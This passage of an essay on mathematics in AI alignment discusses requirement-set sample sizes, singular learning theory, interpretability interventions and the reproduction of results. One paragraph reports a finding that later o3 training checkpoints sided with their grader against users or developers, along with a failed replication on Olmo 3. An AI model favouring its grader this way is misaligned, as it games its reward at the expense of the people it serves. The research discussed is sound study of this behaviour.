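new requirements, rounded up. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, this is 3,506 requirements, and the full procedure uses 70,120 examples. Suppose the system passes every training requirement and the estimated gap is zero. Its true average violation could still be 0.1, which is compatible with complete failure on one requirement in ten.

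Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that needs fewer examples. But no statistical method can supply thousands of independent requirements that faithfully represent what people want, and they acknowledge that choosing these requirements is still an open problem. They contrast this with proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker tests for exactly the result people want.

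### The mathematics of good definitions

Mathematicians can still contribute to these questions. Levine considers fixing each failure in the imaginary inequality tool to be mathematics in its own right, whether the fix is a better specification, scoring rule, set of training examples or test. Judging whether a definition captures an idea is a large part of what mathematicians learn to do.

The complexity of a neural network is a good example. Statisticians traditionally measured a model's complexity by counting its parameters, but this count doesn't explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels still predict new cases well. Two models might each have two parameters, *a* and *b*, between −1 and 1. The first has an error of *a*² + *b*², which is zero only when both parameters are zero. The second has an error of *a*²*b*², which is zero when either parameter is. Although the models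 have the same number of parameters, about 5.6 per cent of the second model's settings have an error below 0.0001, compared with about 0.008 per cent of the first's, a difference of about 700 times.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed with tools from algebraic geometry, replaces the parameter count with a learning coefficient. The coefficient measures how quickly the share of parameter settings with low enough error shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. An engineer who had watched thousands of training runs would probably not have invented it. AISI suggests tracking a local version of the coefficient to distinguish phases of training.

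Watanabe's theorem concerns a method that averages over all settings, weighted by how well they fit the data. Ordinary training finds one setting by repeated small adjustments, and Levine lists it as an open question whether the coefficient also predicts which setting training finds. Mathematicians supplied a better definition than the parameter count, but someone still has to test experimentally whether it measures what matters in a real training run. Mathematicians also can't assume that their skill will stay scarce, since Levine wrote the survey with AI collaborators.

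### Working practices

A theorist can begin by writing down the claim a developer would need, then list what must be true of training for a theorem to establish it. For a proof about debate, the list would include AISI's condition that training has come near the equilibrium. The theorist can check the other assumptions with the method AISI proposes for studying unexplained engineering practices, isolating one variable at a time and testing hypotheses about it. For example, if removing the randomness of small batches doesn't change a result, the theorist has some reason to leave that randomness out of the model.

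Theorists should test their assumptions with someone who trains models, early enough for the results to change the mathematics. The designers of the medical match tried their procedure on old rankings before anyone's job depended on it. Alignment theorists can use small models in which they control whether an assumption holds. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* did this by freezing the early layers.

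Theorists who make claims about what happens inside a network need to intervene as well as observe. Levine gives the example of a sentence beginning "The keys on the table". A direction in the network's activity may predict that the subject is plural without affecting the next word. To test this, researchers can replace that part of the activity with its value from a singular sentence and see whether "is" becomes more likely than "are".

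A result from one model also needs checking on others. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run sided more with their grader against users or developers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. The models and their training differ, so this does not refute the result for o3. Olmo's developers had published versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, which let vigji make the attempt during a training course. Because vigji also released the code and every test output, others can investigate why the effect did not appear.

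Developers who rely on a set of requirements should keep some of them out of training, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose, and have people who did not design the system help choose them. For AI-written proofs, alignment teams could adapt STOC's rule that an author must explain the work. In *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow (2026) reports a similar proposal from theory faculty that hiring committees test how well candidates understand their own recent papers. On an alignment team, the author should explain the proof to an engineer who will use the theorem, and should be able to say which assumption is most likely to fail in the next training run.
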